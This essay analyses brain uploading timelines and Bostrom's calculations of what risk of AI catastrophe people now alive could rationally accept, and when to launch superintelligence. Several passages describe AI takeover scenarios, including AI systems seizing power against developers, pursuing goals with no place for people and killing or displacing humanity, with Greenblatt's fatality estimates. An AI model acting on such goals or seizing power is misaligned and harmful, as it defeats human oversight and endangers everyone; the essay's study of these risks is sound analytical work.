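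In their scale of success for brain emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that behaves like a typical member of its species from one that keeps most of a particular individual's memories and skills. Whether the second would be the same person is a further question. No emulation of any animal has reached even the lower level.

### How long it would take without superintelligence

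Schons, a physician who led the 2025 report, thinks a good emulation of a fly or a young fish is three to eight years away. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these numbers optimistic and says the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later than that. Other forecasts are similar. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives "a few decades", and in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) found a significant chance of success before 2064 if emulation is possible at all.

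Mapping a brain would also have to become much cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would cost more than $7 billion, nearly all of it to pay people to check the tracing. Schons now thinks new methods could bring this down to about $100 million. But extrapolating from present costs, he estimates that mapping the first human brain would cost about $100 billion, more than he expects the whole emulation to cost in the 2040s.

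His dates are also for a generic human brain, built from data on many people. Uploading a particular person would come later. A 50-year-old today will be 72 in 2048 and 92 if the date slips by 20 years, so they will probably die before anyone can upload them. A 20-year-old has a reasonable chance, especially if the field grows. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people now work directly on brain emulation. Because the scan uses a dead brain, older people who die before uploading is possible could still be uploaded later if their brains are well preserved.

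AI already helps with some of this. PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google, reduces the human checking of wiring maps by a factor of about 80. AI companies have also paid for most of the progress in the chips that an emulation would run on. But better software can't make up for missing measurements, and Schons doubts that gains in a few steps will speed up the whole process much, because so many of the others involve handling delicate tissue.

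Uploading could come much sooner if a general AI did the science itself. The memo estimates that such an AI would need at least six months to produce the first human upload, and more realistically over a year. It would have to work out the learning rules from neurons grown in dishes, which take one to three months to mature, then test everything on mice, and then scan a human brain. This estimate leaves little time for failures, and it is hard to see how anyone could confirm within a year that an upload's personality stays stable for decades. Still, even if it takes five years, uploading could be ready about as soon as rejuvenation.

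### The argument for uploads first

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compares three routes to AI that can do whatever humans can. The first is to write it from scratch, which is roughly what AI companies are doing. The second is neuromorphic AI, which borrows the brain's main principles without copying any particular person's brain. The third is to upload people. Eth agrees with Bostrom that neuromorphic AI is the most dangerous, because it would be as messy and hard to understand as a brain but lack a person's compassion. Eth thinks uploading is the safest route and should come first if possible.

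He first argues that an upload of a kind person would already care about other people, whereas nobody knows how to write down fairness or happiness in a form that a computer can follow. Society could also choose whom to upload, and psychologists already know something about identifying dangerous people. This is the strongest part of his argument, but it requires a very accurate copy, and an upload might do useful work long before engineers had got the emotions right. Good people can also behave badly when they gain enormous power, and waking up as software would be extremely strange. Hanson has described a world in which businesses copy whichever uploads earn the most money, and Eth admits that this kind of competition could matter more than anyone's wish to choose ethical people.

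Eth also expects mistakes with uploads to be easier to correct. The world already contains billions of human-level minds and none of them has taken over, so one bad upload probably wouldn't either. A brain's tangled structure would also make it hard for an upload to improve itself quickly. This seems right for a single upload running at normal speed, but less so for ten thousand copies of the same ambitious person.

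The assumption about speed is the weakest part of the case for developing uploads first. Eth relies on Hanson's guess that uploads might think 1,000 times faster than people, which would give them centuries to work on AI safety within a few months. The 2026 memo puts the limit at about five times human speed on current chips, because thousands of chips have to exchange data for every tenth of a millisecond of brain activity. By its figures, 1% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 20 uploads. These would do the work of at most 100 people, who would be far cheaper to hire. Chips designed for emulation might be much faster, but someone would have to develop them first.

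If uploads were trustworthy and fast, they would probably be better than ordinary researchers at making superintelligence safe. Eth argues that if a team of these uploads couldn't do it, biological humans would be even less likely to. The argument is convincing, but the uploads would have to exist before superintelligence does. The memo's author expects human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, while even Schons's optimistic date for a generic human emulation is more than 20 years away.

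A long pause on AI could allow uploads to arrive before superintelligence, so the memo estimates how much early spending on emulation would help. It supposes that governments pause AI once it is good enough to help build uploads, which then take 12 months to arrive. An extra $100 million spent beforehand would bring them forward by about 0.3 months. The money would make a difference only if the pause collapsed in the 0.3 months between the earlier arrival date and the original one. If the pause has the same chance of collapsing in each month it lasts, the probability of this is greatest when the average pause is 12 months. It is then 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%. People who want uploads first would do much better to work on making the pause last.

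### Bostrom's objections

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom worried that trying to build uploads would produce neuromorphic (brain-like) AI first. To emulate a brain, scientists have to learn a lot about how it works, and someone could use this knowledge to build such an AI years before anyone could copy a whole person.

He also argued that uploads would only postpone the main danger. People or uploads would eventually build machine superintelligence, because a mind designed from scratch can be more powerful than one that has to keep the structure of a human brain. Humanity would then have to survive two dangerous transitions, first to uploads and then to superintelligence. If superintelligence came first, humanity would face only one.

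Suppose that going straight to superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. Developing uploads first might carry a 5% risk when the uploads arrive and, thanks to their help, a 12% risk when superintelligence follows. The chance of surviving both is 0.95 × 0.88, or about 84%, so the total risk is about 16%, which is lower than going straight there. But if the uploads reduce the later risk only to 18%, the total is about 22%, which is higher. The result also depends on how likely the project is to produce neuromorphic AI instead of uploads, which is Bostrom's worry. Suppose the uploads would reduce the later risk to 12%, but there is a 15% chance of getting neuromorphic AI instead, with a 40% risk of catastrophe. The total is then about 20%, roughly the same as going straight to superintelligence.

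There are good reasons to expect uploads to make the second transition safer. Uploads would be closer in speed to the new AI than biological humans are, so they might find it easier to control. The group that developed uploading could also have a long lead over its rivals, and so less reason to rush. Eth puts a lot of weight on advantages like these. Bostrom concluded that uploads would probably make the first transition safer, but that it was unclear whether they would reduce the combined risk of both transitions.

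Even so, he thought that some people should promote emulation. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on the book, he thought this made more sense for people who doubt that humans can solve the control problem (how to keep a superintelligence doing what its makers want) without help, and who worry less about neuromorphic AI, the second transition or a world with several competing powers. It also made more sense for people who want superintelligence to come neither very early nor very late, and who expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time, since otherwise promoting emulation won't change which comes first.

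A middle-aged transhumanist could easily accept that last condition. The timing condition is the hardest to meet today. In 2014 it was reasonable to think the two technologies might arrive at about the same time, but AI has since advanced much faster. Only a long halt to AI development would bring their arrival times close together again.

### Making humans smarter first

Like uploads-first, Yudkowsky and Soares's plan to enhance human intelligence during a halt relies on minds with human motives to solve the safety problem. It has the advantage that nobody needs to scan or emulate a brain. It would also give AI companies less to copy, because scientists can find genes that affect intelligence without learning how the brain computes.

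The usual objection to enhancing researchers' intelligence is that it would take decades. If parents used genetic methods to have unusually intelligent children from 2030, the first of them would turn 25 in 2055, when someone who is 50 now would be 79. Selecting embryos over several generations could take a century or more. Methods that worked on adults would be much faster, but no one has shown that any drug, gene therapy or implant can turn a good researcher into a great one. Enhanced researchers would also still think at biological speed, so the halt would have to continue while they worked.

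These delays are acceptable to someone who puts humanity's survival first. A transhumanist over 50 would probably die before benefiting from the plan, unless other therapies kept them alive or their brain was preserved until then. A 20-year-old could support the plan and still hope to benefit from it.

### When partial success does harm

Some critics of emulation research think it is harmful unless it succeeds completely. A project that aims to emulate a person will first produce partial results, such as an accurate model of how a neuron learns or a working patch of cortex, which AI companies could use immediately. If the project then stalled, it would have made AI more powerful without producing an upload, and most very difficult projects don't fully succeed. Keeping the work secret might prevent this, but secrecy would be hard to maintain for decades in a project of the necessary size.

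Using machine learning to fill gaps in the biological data would make the problem worse. A team that doesn't know how a certain kind of neuron changes over a day can train a substitute until the model performs well. The result may be clever, but each substitute makes it less like the person whose good character was supposed to make it safe. Eon's fly is a harmless example, since its walking came from trained software.

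In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that engineers could copy a brain by recording its parts and the rules that each part follows, without understanding how these produce intelligence. If so, an emulation project might not teach AI companies much. But they accepted that some understanding would be necessary in practice. Every upload also needs the rules by which neurons learn, and these may be what designers of brain-like AI most want.

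How much harm this does depends on what else is happening in AI. The memo estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day, because neuroscience now contributes so little to AI progress. That is an average, and one important discovery about learning could have a much larger effect. But while companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, a small risk of helping them is not a strong reason to stop studying the brain.

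During a long halt to AI, the same research would be much more dangerous. Brain science might then be the fastest remaining route to powerful AI, and people would have a strong reason to misuse it. This is a problem for the uploads-first plan, which needs a halt to work. A halt could also stop uploading itself. The Sanders and Casar bill defines superintelligence so broadly that a court might decide the ban covered a working upload.

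Some kinds of brain research are safer than others. A wiring map of the cortex, for example, mostly records what one brain has learned and reveals much less about how it learned. Maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem, which produce drives such as hunger and fear, might even help with AI safety by showing how evolution made people care about each other. Mapping would also answer part of Bostrom's objection. If complete human maps already existed when scientists worked out how the cortex learns, uploads might follow brain-like AI by a few years instead of several decades.

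Eth would fund nanoscale probes that could record activity inside synapses in a living brain. He argues that these would help uploading more than neuromorphic AI, because uploading is unlikely to succeed without them. But he also says that they would help neuroscience in general, which makes it hard to be confident that uploading would gain more, so better wiring maps seem a safer choice.

### Faster brain research or faster AI?

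For someone who hopes to be uploaded, the value of brain research depends mainly on when superintelligence arrives. If it arrives within about ten years and goes well, it will redo most of today's work in a few months. The memo's estimate that $100 million would save 0.3 months applies here too. At a death rate of 2% a year, getting uploads 0.3 months sooner would improve a 70-year-old's chance of living to see them by about 0.05 percentage points. Getting superintelligence a year sooner would improve it by about two points, if the earlier launch were no more dangerous.

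If governments halt AI for decades, or if AI turns out to be much harder than expected, brain research will largely determine when uploading becomes possible. The field's budget is probably only tens of millions of dollars a year, so a few wealthy donors could multiply it. Young people would benefit most. They could treat brain research as insurance against a long AI delay, and the better this insurance is, the less they lose by supporting the delay.

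Uploading researchers should start with scanning, brain preservation and rigorous tests on small animals. This work would be useful whether or not superintelligence comes, and AI companies could use little of it. It makes sense to leave the brain's learning rules until later. A safe superintelligence could work them out quickly, and without one, studying them is the part of the research most likely to produce a dangerous AI. Under a permanent ban on AI, though, biologists would eventually have to discover the rules themselves or give up on uploading.

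## Launching now or never: expected benefit against catastrophic risk

Most people over 50 will probably die before rejuvenation or uploading arrives, unless superintelligence speeds up the research. Some transhumanists conclude that even a very dangerous launch would be better for them than none. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. If nobody builds superintelligence, everyone now alive will die, most of them within a few decades.
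2. A superintelligence that worked as intended could prevent most of those deaths.
3. People who will otherwise die should accept a large risk of dying sooner in return for a good chance of living much longer.
4. So it is worth taking a large risk of catastrophe to launch superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

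The claim that everyone will otherwise die is close to certain for a 70-year-old but less so for a 20-year-old, who may live to see ordinary research cure ageing. The claim about large risks assumes a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only through its effect on people who exist or will exist regardless of the choice. Someone who also counts people who might never be born could accept both factual claims and still think the risk far too high.

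### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to heart surgery. Without an operation, a patient with advanced coronary disease might live for several more months. The chance of a fatal heart attack on any given day is small, but it adds up. An operation could kill the patient on the table, but if it works, they get many more years in better health.

He offers this as a replacement for a more popular comparison, Russian roulette, which Hunt and Yampolskiy used in the title of their 2023 article *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*. Someone who refuses to play goes home and lives a normal life, and someone who plays and survives is no better off, so even a tiny risk is too much. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) uses a similar comparison, in which Boeing's head of safety tells passengers before take-off that the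 next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. A passenger who gets off the plane loses only a trip.

Bostrom is right that refusing to launch has its own dangers, unlike refusing to play roulette. But his comparison to a patient considering surgery fits some people much better than others. It fits an 85-year-old with heart failure, but a healthy 20-year-old is more like someone with a slow disease and 60 good years ahead, and most doctors would tell that person to wait for a better operation. Bostrom accepts that a patient should consider whether a more skilful surgeon will become available.

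Surgeons know roughly how many patients die in bypass operations because they have performed so many, but nobody has ever launched a superintelligence, so there is no similar record from which to estimate the risk. A failed launch could also kill billions of people who never agreed to it, whereas a failed operation kills one patient who consented.

### The break-even risk

To make the comparison exact, Bostrom calculates life expectancy with and without a launch. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years if a launch goes well. Let x be the risk of catastrophe. Launching gives people 1,400 years with probability 1 − x and nothing otherwise, so it raises their life expectancy if

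(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 shows that 1 − x must be more than about 0.03, so x must be below about 97%. At this break-even risk, launching now and never launching give the same expected benefit. A person who accepted a 97% risk would probably die at once, but would have a 3% chance of living for about 1,400 years. That averages 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they would have had otherwise.

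The 40-year figure is the world's life expectancy at birth, about 73, minus the median age of a little over 30, rounded down. The 1,400-year figure is roughly 1 ÷ 0.0007, the average lifespan if everyone kept a healthy twenty-year-old's 0.07% annual risk of death, though half would die within about 1,000 years.

Bostrom calls this figure conservative because superintelligence could also prevent many accidents and infections. When a reader of the paper's online version objected that he could equally have chosen a million years, Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily". He wanted to answer critics of AI who claim or imply that a high risk must shorten life expectancy. With a million years, the break-even risk would be 99.996%. The 97% is therefore high because Bostrom assumed a very long life, and we can learn very little about AI from it.

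If instead nobody solves ageing and people gain only 20 years, they have 60 years left rather than 40. Launching then raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 60 > 40, so x must be below one third. In general, the break-even risk is 1 minus the ratio of years left without superintelligence to years left with it. Bostrom also allows for quality of life. If each year after launch were twice as good as a year now, the break-even risk for a 20-year gain would rise from one third to two thirds.

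The formula gives different answers at different ages:

| Person | Years left without superintelligence | Break-even risk if they gain 20 years | If they gain 100 years | If they live 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-year-old | 60 | 25% | 63% | 96% |
| Average person | 40 | 33% | 71% | 97% |
| 70-year-old | 15 | 57% | 87% | 99% |

Age matters a lot when the gain is modest, but very little when it is enormous.

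Doubts about whether superintelligence could cure ageing at all have to be very strong to make much difference. If a launch that goes well has only a one-in-ten chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise leaves them with their 40, the average is 176 years and the break-even risk is still 77%. With a one-in-a-hundred chance, the break-even risk falls to about 25%.

It matters much more whether people could get the long life without superintelligence. Suppose a 20-year-old thinks ordinary research has a 50% chance of giving them 1,400 years. They would then average 730 years without superintelligence, and the break-even risk would fall from 96% to 48%. If they were 90% sure that ordinary research would succeed, the break-even risk would be about 10%. One of Bostrom's readers complained that the paper models many rates of progress in AI safety but never estimates the chance that ordinary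 research succeeds. Bostrom answered that technical progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, but gave no number. This probability hardly matters for a 70-year-old, but it could easily be the most important number in the calculation for a 20-year-old.

Most people would probably refuse such a gamble. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000. He expects that they wouldn't name 95%, 20% or even 1%, and would find the question absurd. But most people don't believe that anyone can offer them 1,000 years, and many don't want it. Transhumanists are the people most likely to take the offer seriously. Even they may not think that 1,400 years is worth 35 times as much as 40, and if they don't, their break-even risk is lower.

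### Now or later

The calculation behind the 97% compares launching now with never launching, so it gives no reason to prefer launching now to launching in ten years. People who oppose a pause on AI sometimes cite the figure as though it were an argument for launching now.

Suppose that launching today carries a 50% risk of catastrophe and that ten years of safety research would reduce it to 25%. If people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5% die each year, so about 78% would still be alive after ten years. Life expectancy would be 40 years with no launch, 700 years with a launch today and about 827 years with a launch in ten years. Under these assumptions, even someone who accepts every step of the argument for launching should prefer to wait the ten years.

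If the same ten years reduced the risk only to 45%, waiting would give about 609 years and launching today would be better. The break-even risk is 97% in both cases, so it can't determine whether to launch now or wait. For people who care only about those now alive, it is a good argument against a permanent ban on superintelligence, but not against a pause.

### Having more to lose

Hoping for a very long life can also seem a reason to be more careful. A one-in-10,000 risk of death shortens expected life by about two days for someone with 60 years left, and by about seven weeks for someone with 1,400 years left. Someone who expected to live that long would have good reason to drive slowly and give up motorcycling. By the same reasoning, transhumanists should be more afraid of AI than other people are, because they would lose centuries of life in a catastrophe instead of decades.

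The motorcyclist already has the long life, though, and will keep it by staying home. Today's transhumanists don't have it yet, and they could miss it through an AI catastrophe or by dying of a stroke two years before the therapy arrives. Their best choice is the one that gives them the highest chance of getting it.

Consider the same choice as before, between launching now at 50% risk and launching in ten years at 25%. Suppose also that rejuvenation takes another ten years after launch, and use approximate American death rates. The chance of receiving the therapy is the chance that the launch goes well multiplied by the chance of living long enough:

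| Person | Launch now | Launch in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 20-year-old | About 50% | 0.75 × 0.97 = 73% |
| 70-year-old | 0.5 × 0.75 = 38% | 0.75 × 0.3 = 23% |

The 20-year-old should want to wait and the 70-year-old should not, even though both could gain the same number of centuries. This would still be true if the therapy gave them 14,000 years instead of 1,400, although each would then have ten times as much to lose.

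The argument for caution works only for people who can still reach the long life after a delay. It can support a permanent ban on superintelligence only for those who expect to reach the long life some other way. Bostrom accepts this form of the argument. He told a reader that if people could become "individually and collectively safe", concern for those now alive would favour much slower and more careful AI development. Being safe in this sense would mean protection from wars and engineered pandemics as well as from old age.

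In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), Binder found that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of catastrophe of a few per cent to launch AGI, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. Waiting is more dangerous for individuals because a quarter of 70-year-olds will die in the next ten years, while humanity is unlikely to die out in any given decade.

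Binder therefore worries that better safety techniques may not always make humanity safer. A selfish head of state, for example, might be willing to launch at a 30% risk but not at 60%. If researchers halved a 60% risk, this leader would launch, and humanity would face a 30% risk that it would otherwise have avoided.

### How large the risk is

Yudkowsky and Soares give the highest estimate of the risk, considering catastrophe nearly certain. In their view, training makes an AI behave well in tests but doesn't let its makers choose its ultimate goals. They expect that a superintelligence would then pursue goals that have no place for people, and that nobody could stop it.

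In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Fortune (2026). He gave this estimate after a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or making it want what its makers intend, and isn't clearly on track to get one. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* reports that he considers the risk from current models low but worries about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves.

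Axios lists similar figures from other well-known people. Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes other than extinction.

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board in September 2026. According to Axios, he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without better alignment, and says that "most people could die" as a result. He also said he shares the fear of AI entering a rapid cycle of self-improvement.

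Barnett is at the other end of the range and thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction directly. He and his co-authors think Yudkowsky and Soares's account makes too few testable predictions.

These numbers are hard to compare because they describe different events. The break-even calculation is based on the risk if somebody launches superintelligence. Hubinger's figure is the chance of extinction within ten years, whether or not anybody launches superintelligence in that time. If he thought there was an even chance of a launch by then, and that only a launch could cause extinction, his 10% would mean a 20% risk from a launch. Christiano's warning is about losing control, which might not kill everyone.

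These estimates are guesses about systems that don't exist yet, made by people who know a lot about current ones. Axios notes that inside an AI company, a 10% risk can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The wide disagreement among the estimates probably deserves more weight than any single number.

Still, apart from Yudkowsky and Soares, everyone here who gives a number puts the risk far below 97%. If a launch offered 1,400 years, nearly all of them would have to agree that people now alive would live longer on average with a launch today than with none. The result changes if the gain is only 20 years. The break-even risk then falls to 33%, not far above some of these estimates, and to 25% for a 20-year-old.

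Few people on either side base their position on the 97% figure. Yudkowsky and Soares appear to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, a reader who favours acceleration admitted that his case depends "in large part on the risk being low". He needs the risk to be low because the real alternative is to launch later, after more safety work. If the only alternative were never to launch, even a high risk would be acceptable.

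### Takeover and death

A takeover happens when AI systems seize effectively all power against their developers' intentions. It would be a disaster, but people could survive it, so to calculate the risk of catastrophe from the chance of a takeover, someone has to estimate how many people a takeover would kill.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average and would have about a 25% chance of killing everyone. He describes the piece as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He counts anything done to people's minds without their consent as death if they would consider it equally bad.

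He considers three ways people might die. The AI systems might kill them in order to win or keep power. They might want to harm people, which he thinks is unlikely. Or they might build factories and power plants on such a scale that the Earth becomes uninhabitable, for example because the waste heat boils the oceans.

The industrial expansion would kill everyone by default, but Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay it by less than a month and take less than a billionth of the resources that the AI could eventually use. An AI that cared about people only slightly might therefore spare them. He gives about an 85% chance that the AI would have at least this much motivation to spare people, either because it cares about them or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward it for doing so. He also sees about a 20% chance that a small motivation wouldn't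 be enough, for instance because several AIs are racing each other and none can risk slowing down. After further adjustments, he arrives at a 15% chance that industrial expansion causes extinction.

Adding the other causes brings the chance of extinction to about 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. The expected share of people who die is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or roughly half.

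The conclusion depends mostly on the 85% figure, which has very little evidence behind it. A reader who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%. He argued that if developers could make an AI care about real people in a way those people would welcome, they would probably have prevented the takeover as well. If the reader's figure is right, industrial expansion alone would usually kill everyone.

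Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, also disagrees with Greenblatt. He expects a takeover to cause either relatively few deaths or extinction, with little in between, because people would fight back. A takeover with a 50% chance of killing everyone and a 50% chance of killing nobody would give each person the same chance of survival as one that was certain to kill half the population, but the two would be very different for anyone who cares whether humanity continues.

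If Greenblatt is right, a 40% chance of takeover means about a 20% risk of catastrophe. Bostrom suggests that even a 100% chance of launching a misaligned superintelligence could plausibly be tolerable, since it might not kill everyone. That would be true only if the survivors did well. If a takeover were certain, half of all people died and the rest lived out their remaining 40 years, the average would be 20 years, which is worse than never launching. The survivors would have to live for more than 80 years on average to make up for the deaths. An AI willing to spend a billionth of its resources on people might cure their ageing, but it might instead only shelter them, or treat them in ways worse than death.

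### Killing 97% of people so that 3% live longer

One of Bostrom's readers attacked the whole calculation by treating the risk of catastrophe as the expected share of people killed. If a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, then launching at nearly 97% risk is no better than deliberately killing about 8 billion people so that the other 250 million can live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find monstrous.

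The reader added that the launch is the worse of the two for anyone who cares at all about future generations. The 250 million survivors could have children and rebuild, whereas the launch would probably leave nobody alive. Choosing the survivors at random, or in whole families, would make the killing fairer, but still not acceptable.

Bostrom replied that his simple calculation shows only that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk is "acceptable". He added that it leaves out how the benefits are distributed and whether extra years become less valuable as people get more of them. This describes the simple calculation fairly, but his conclusions go further. He writes in the paper's summary that, in his models, "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". The reader also pointed out that one of the later models supports launching at a 32% risk,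 which by the same reasoning is like killing a third of humanity.

He also replied that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress. Most people think that killing is worse than letting die. But a company that launches a superintelligence is doing more than allowing progress, especially if it believes that the launch will probably kill everyone. The distinction is a much stronger defence for a government that decides not to ban AI than for the company.

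His last reply was about fairness. Killing a random 97% would give everyone the same chance but very unequal results, since a few people would live for centuries and the rest would die, whereas a failed launch would kill everyone. That difference matters to people who care about equality, but it hardly makes the launch attractive.

The objection shows that a higher average lifespan isn't enough to make a gamble with other people's lives permissible. Transhumanists who would refuse to kill 97% of people for the sake of the rest need some further reason to launch at the same risk, and Bostrom's replies don't provide a strong one. The arithmetic still holds, since a person who cared only about their own survival would have a 3% chance either way and no reason to prefer one option.

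### What earlier generations would have done

Another of Bostrom's readers applied the reasoning to the past. People in every earlier generation were also going to die and could also have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. If they had, the reader thought, humanity would probably have died out long ago.

Taken literally, this is unfair to the argument, because earlier generations had no gamble worth taking. The first emperor of China is said to have died after swallowing mercury that he hoped would make him immortal. For someone with 40 years left, a potion that either grants 1,400 years or kills is worth drinking only if it works at least about 3% of the time. Mercury never works, so by this calculation he should have refused it.

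The objection is stronger against a gamble with a small but real chance of success. Suppose each generation could try something that had a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years, a 10% chance of killing everyone and an 85% chance of leaving them with their usual 40 years. The gamble would raise the average lifespan from 40 years to 104 (0.05 × 1,400 + 0.85 × 40), so by this calculation every generation should accept. But if each generation did so until the gamble either succeeded or killed everyone, the chance of extinction would be two in three. Each generation would be right about its own life expectancy, but it would give no weight to the people who would never be born if it lost.

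Bostrom didn't directly answer the point about earlier generations. He replied that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct on its own, but that it could be part of a more complex view, so it is worth working out. He also argued that governments already care much more about their present citizens than about people who might live thousands of years from now. The reader agreed, but pointed out that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they could all expect to live out happy lives.

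## How long to wait when waiting makes AI safer

For people now alive, the best launch date depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe and how many people die in the meantime. Bostrom combines the two in a formula, assuming that waiting makes AI safer, which opponents of a slowdown dispute. Under his main assumptions, if launching today carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, the best wait is never more than about ten years. A more realistic death rate lengthens that by several years.

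### The timing formula

The model needs four numbers:

- m₀ is the annual death rate before launch. Bostrom uses 1/40, or 2.5%, which gives people 40 more years on average.
- m₁ is the annual death rate after a launch that goes well. He uses 1/1,400, or about 0.07%.
- p₀ is the risk of catastrophe if launch happened today.
- g is the rate of safety progress. If g is 10%, a 50% risk falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two.

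Since the risk falls continuously and not in yearly steps, the formula replaces g with r = −ln(1 − g), which is 0.105 when g is 10%. After t years the risk is p = p₀ × e^(−rt), and a person's chance of still being alive is e^(−m₀t). Their expected remaining life is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p) / m₁

The first part is the time they can expect to live before launch, which is never more than 40 years. The second is their chance of being alive at launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by 1,400 years.

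To find the best date, compare launching at some moment with waiting slightly longer. People who die during the wait lose a 1 − p chance of 1,400 years, so waiting costs m₀(1 − p)/m₁ per year. In return, the risk falls by rp a year, which is worth rp/m₁, and people also live through the year itself, which is worth 1. The best date is when the cost equals the gain:

m₀(1 − p)/m₁ = rp/m₁ + 1

Multiplying by m₁ and solving for p gives the launch threshold:

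p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Above this level, another year of waiting saves more than it costs. Below it, waiting costs more than it saves. The best wait is the time the risk takes to fall from p₀ to the threshold:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the answer is negative, the risk is already below the threshold and the best wait is zero.

If the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth each year, the threshold for launching is 0.0243 ÷ 0.1304, or 18.6%, and the risk reaches it after 9.4 years. In the first year, waiting lowers the risk by five percentage points, while 2.5% of people die and lose about a 50% chance of benefiting from a successful launch, which offsets only 1.25 points of the gain. After nine years, another year of waiting lowers the risk by only about two points, and the deaths offset about the same amount, because each person who dies misses a launch with an 81% chance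 of going well.

If there is no safety progress, r is zero and the threshold is 97%, the same as the break-even risk. The choice between now and never is therefore a special case of the timing model in which waiting does not make AI safer.

### Why slow and fast progress both mean shorter waits

| Safety progress per year | Launch threshold | Best wait if risk is 20% today | If 50% | If 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
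| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years | 21.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The table in Bostrom's paper gives 14.3 years instead of 31.4. A reader who programmed the model found the mistake, and the formula confirms the correction.)

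If the risk falls by 1% of its current level each year, a year of waiting reduces a 50% risk by only half a percentage point, which is less than the 1.25 points lost to deaths during that year. The risk would take 160 years to fall to 10%, and everyone who was waiting would have died of other causes by then. If the risk falls by 90% a year, it drops from 50% to 5% in the first year and to about 1% before the end of the second, so further waiting soon brings little benefit. For someone who starts at a 50% risk, the longest optimal wait is about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7% or 8% a year. If it falls by less than about 2.3% a year, launching at once is best.

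The threshold doesn't depend on today's risk. Two people who agree that safety improves by 10% a year should both launch when the risk falls to 18.6%, even if one thinks the risk is 50% now and the other thinks it is 95%. The pessimist waits six years longer. They disagree much more if one expects safety to improve by 1% a year and the other by 50%, because their thresholds are then 69% and 3.4%.

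Launching a few years before or after the best date lowers life expectancy only slightly. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, life expectancy is 700 years for a launch today and about 910 for a launch at the best date. Launching after either five or fifteen years gives about 875, which is 4% less than the best. Waiting becomes worse than launching today only after 28 years.

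The reader who corrected the table used this to show how much longer people could wait if they gave up some life expectancy. With a 20% risk and 10% progress, the best wait is eight months and life expectancy is 1,120 years. Someone willing to give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations could wait 11 years. With the same sacrifice, every wait in Bostrom's basic table rose to at least four years. A person who hopes for centuries of life could therefore want a long delay even if they cared much less about future people than about themselves.

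### What uploading changes

An uploaded person with backups might live far longer than 1,400 years, but this makes a quick launch only slightly more attractive. If backups bring m₁ close to zero, the threshold becomes m₀/(m₀ + r). With 10% progress, the threshold rises from 18.6% to 19.2%, and the best wait starting from 50% gets about three months shorter.

| Average life after a launch that goes well | Launch threshold | Best wait from 50% |
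|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 6.4% | 19.5 years |
| 140 years | 13.7% | 12.3 years |
| 1,400 years | 18.6% | 9.4 years |
| Unlimited | 19.2% | 9.1 years |

The first century of extra life that somebody expects from superintelligence greatly affects how long they should wait. Somebody who expects only 20 extra years should wait twice as long as somebody who expects 1,400, because they have less to gain and would be risking much the same life. Beyond the first century, more years hardly change how long to wait, because they make dying of a stroke before launch and dying in a failed launch worse by the same proportion.

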